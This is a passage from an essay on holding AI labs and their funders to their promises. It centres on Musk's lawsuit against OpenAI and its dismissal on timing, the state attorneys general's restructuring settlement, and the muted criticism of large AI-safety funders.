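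In January 2026 the judge ruled that the evidence was strong enough for a trial. Her ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes an email Musk sent his co-founders on 20 September 2017, saying he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up, and he used nearly the same words in court almost nine years later.

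Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he didn't want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a business three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit away from Musk and convert it without him.

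These notes are damaging, but they do not show that Altman and Brockman had already decided to deceive Musk. Brockman seems to have been arguing with himself. He wanted a business, wanted Musk gone, and thought Musk would have a fair complaint if it happened that way. That September he had also asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

### Who can enforce a charity's promise

OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue even if there was a trust. For a long time only California's attorney general had the right to enforce one. In 1964 the state's supreme court extended that right to people with a special interest in a trust, such as its trustees. In a 2005 case, an appeal court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), over a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The donor had specified what the money was for and which university should get it if UCLA failed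 to comply.

Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could also sue as a donor. OpenAI objected that he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held by another charity. The donor recommends where the money goes but no longer owns it. Gonzalez Rogers answered that ruling against Musk on this point would make "a large swath" of charitable trusts harder to enforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

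The general public still has no such right to sue. The 1964 court wanted to protect charities from harassment, mainly through lawsuits by people with no particular connection to them. That is sensible for a museum or a university, but OpenAI was set up to benefit all humanity, and almost no one can sue if it does something else.

Donors aren't much of a substitute. Open Philanthropy would have found it harder than Musk to bring such a case. It gave its $30 million as general support, which makes it hard to argue that the money was for only one purpose, and its representative was on the board when OpenAI created the for-profit company.

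### An investor accused of helping

Microsoft's part in the case is the closest any of these enforcement efforts has come to a trial of a funder for complicity. Musk accused it of aiding and abetting a breach of duty. Limited liability is no defence to that accusation, because it concerns the investor's own conduct rather than its shareholding.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two other claims against Microsoft but let this one go to trial, because Musk had "considerable evidence" that Microsoft actually knew of wrongdoing and didn't just vaguely suspect it. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft invested its first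 billion dollars the following year.

The legal test resembles Lepora and Goodin's condition that an accomplice must know what he is contributing to, but it is much narrower in practice because it requires knowledge of a specific legal wrong. Scott had a particular promise to particular donors in mind, whereas Tallinn worried in 2021 that another lab would add to the competition, which no law forbade.

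### Less than two hours

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the for-profit structure.

The jury of nine was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision. Both sides had agreed to a verdict form on which jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time, according to The Ringer (2026). The jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they unanimously found that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

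The law limits how long people have to sue so that they don't wait until memories have faded or until they see how valuable a claim becomes. The cut-off dates for Musk's claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. He sued too late if he knew, or should have known, about the subject of his complaint before those dates. The January ruling lists several things he had known for years.

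| Date | What Musk wrote or received | Time before he sued in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | His email about being a fool | Almost 7 years |
| August 2018 | Draft terms for OpenAI's for-profit company | Almost 6 years |
| March 2019 | A draft of the announcement of that company | Nearly 5½ years |
| September 2020 | His own public comment that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI | Nearly 4 years |

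Musk answered that he had realised what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. His account has some support. The draft announcement he received in 2019 stated that investors should never expect a profit. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him that the cap on their profits was more than $250 billion or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the non-profit. Microsoft didn't invest its $10 billion until January 2023.

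His September 2020 comment makes it hard to believe that he suspected nothing, so the verdict looks right on the question the jurors answered.

It works less well as a way to hold a lab to its promises. OpenAI changed gradually over several years, and if a donor had sued in 2019, the answer would have been that the non-profit was still in charge and profits were capped. By the time the change was unmistakable, it was too late to sue over how it began. A donor who relies on the courts has to be ready to sue while the breach looks small and he still hopes to influence the people he is suing.

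### The appeal, and what the case left open

Musk called the result a technicality and promised to appeal. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the question of when someone knew something is one of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn such findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought grounds for a successful appeal were very rare here, since time limits are usually a clear rule.

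By December 2026 there was no public report that Musk had filed the appeal. An xAI appeal reported that summer was in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets. Musk may have had to wait, because a party normally can't appeal in federal court until the judge has resolved every claim. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported a week after the verdict that his lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase, on claims that OpenAI had broken competition law.

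The verdict form shows that the jurors never ruled on the accusations themselves, as The Decoder pointed out, so nobody has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether Altman and Brockman betrayed it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* argues that donors still don't know whether emails between founders can bind a charity as a written gift agreement might. The Roundtable, an association of donors, has been promoting a model law that would let donors sue. Gonzalez Rogers ruled more than once that Musk was entitled to sue, but other courts don't have to follow her.

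Even a complete victory for Musk would have established very little about whether OpenAI's work was dangerous. He complained that OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor, and he could have made the same complaint about a charity that ran an orchestra. When his lawyer asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could testify about, the judge replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. A lab that stayed a non-profit and published everything would have kept both promises Musk described, but it might have been more dangerous, for the reasons Scott Alexander gave in 2015.

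### The officials who could bargain

State attorneys general got more from OpenAI than Musk did. California's attorney general declined to join his lawsuit in April 2025, but OpenAI still needed to avoid a fight with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to restructure. In May 2025 it gave up its plan to free the business from the non-profit's control, and said it had done so after talking to both offices.

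OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit kept control and received 26 per cent of the new company, and Microsoft received 27 per cent. In its settlement with the two states, OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of the non-profit's board could stop the release of a model.

Unlike the trial, this dealt directly with safety. The attorneys general succeeded because OpenAI wanted something from them and they could act before the change instead of years afterwards. But their power came from charity law, so they had no similar power over Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which were never charities. The result also depends on the committee being willing to use its authority against the people who run the company, and the last OpenAI board to try that was replaced after five days.

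### Questions on the forums

People who worked on AI risk had no authority over anyone, but they could ask questions in public. In October 2021 a blogger asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why readers weren't alarmed about OpenAI, and at what point they would be. The discussion included Yudkowsky's view that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage that launching OpenAI had done to humanity's chances of survival. Yudkowsky thought that people in the field had been starting to cooperate, and that Musk had turned AI into a contest over who would own it.

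Yudkowsky had himself helped DeepMind find its first investor, so he was hardly a detached judge. Musk later agreed with part of the charge, saying in 2026 that he had accelerated AI without meaning to. But there is no sign that the criticism influenced what he did in between, and he started xAI less than two years after the post.

Others asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its seat on OpenAI's board. Nobody could have made Moskovitz reply, but to his credit he gave a long answer about the money. The most specific claim about the seat itself was the second-hand one about improvements that a confidentiality agreement kept secret.

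In 2023 a thread on LessWrong asked what funding the labs had led to. Karnofsky's public answer was the guess he had given an interviewer, that a company less interested in the risks would have taken OpenAI's place. His guess is reasonable but answers only part of the question. It leaves out whether he thinks the board seat was worth having, what he tried to change, and whether he would recommend the grant again.

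The natural place to say so would have been the review that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, planned for the end of the three years. If the review took place, the organization does not appear to have published it. Moskovitz had to reread old messages and talk to Karnofsky before he could reply to a stranger, which he probably wouldn't have needed to do if he could have linked to a report. Fowler was still calling for an outside inquiry in 2024.

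Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons for its silence. Karnofsky had duties of confidentiality as a director, and a frank review might have offended people whose cooperation the organization still wanted. But it could have left out the secrets and published its answers to the questions it had told the public in 2017 it would ask.

### Critics who need the money

Critics of Open Philanthropy or Tallinn often have a practical reason to be careful. The two have for years been among the largest funders of AI safety work, and there are few others, so a safety researcher who offends Open Philanthropy may have to change careers.

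Even if Open Philanthropy would never turn down an applicant for criticising it, applicants can't be sure of that, and they lose nothing by keeping quiet. The people best placed to judge the grant to OpenAI, such as former staff and researchers who knew both organisations, are also the most likely to need a grant or a reference. So outsiders may hear less criticism than insiders privately think is fair, and they can't tell how much less.

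Dependence on these funders hasn't silenced everyone in the community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, has taken money from both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, but LessWrong still published Fowler's and Ellen's attacks on them. Tallinn replied to Ellen in the comments, where anyone could argue with him.

But publishing a criticism is easier than getting someone to act on it. Tallinn and Ellen each conceded a point in their debate and became more precise about what they believed, which has some value, but neither seems to have acted differently. After reading the debate, other people may have turned down a job or an investment, as Dai had done earlier, and nobody would know.

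Peers have had more effect when they had something to withhold. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees brought Altman back by threatening to leave all at once. The following spring a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper then reported in Vox that OpenAI had been threatening to take back departing employees' shares if they didn't sign. Within days the company said it would release former employees from the agreements.

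Kokotajlo's refusal made it possible for others to speak. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit and told the court that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit roots. OpenAI had once paid them, but it could no longer punish them for criticising it. Few potential critics of Open Philanthropy or Tallinn have that freedom, because most expect to apply for money again.
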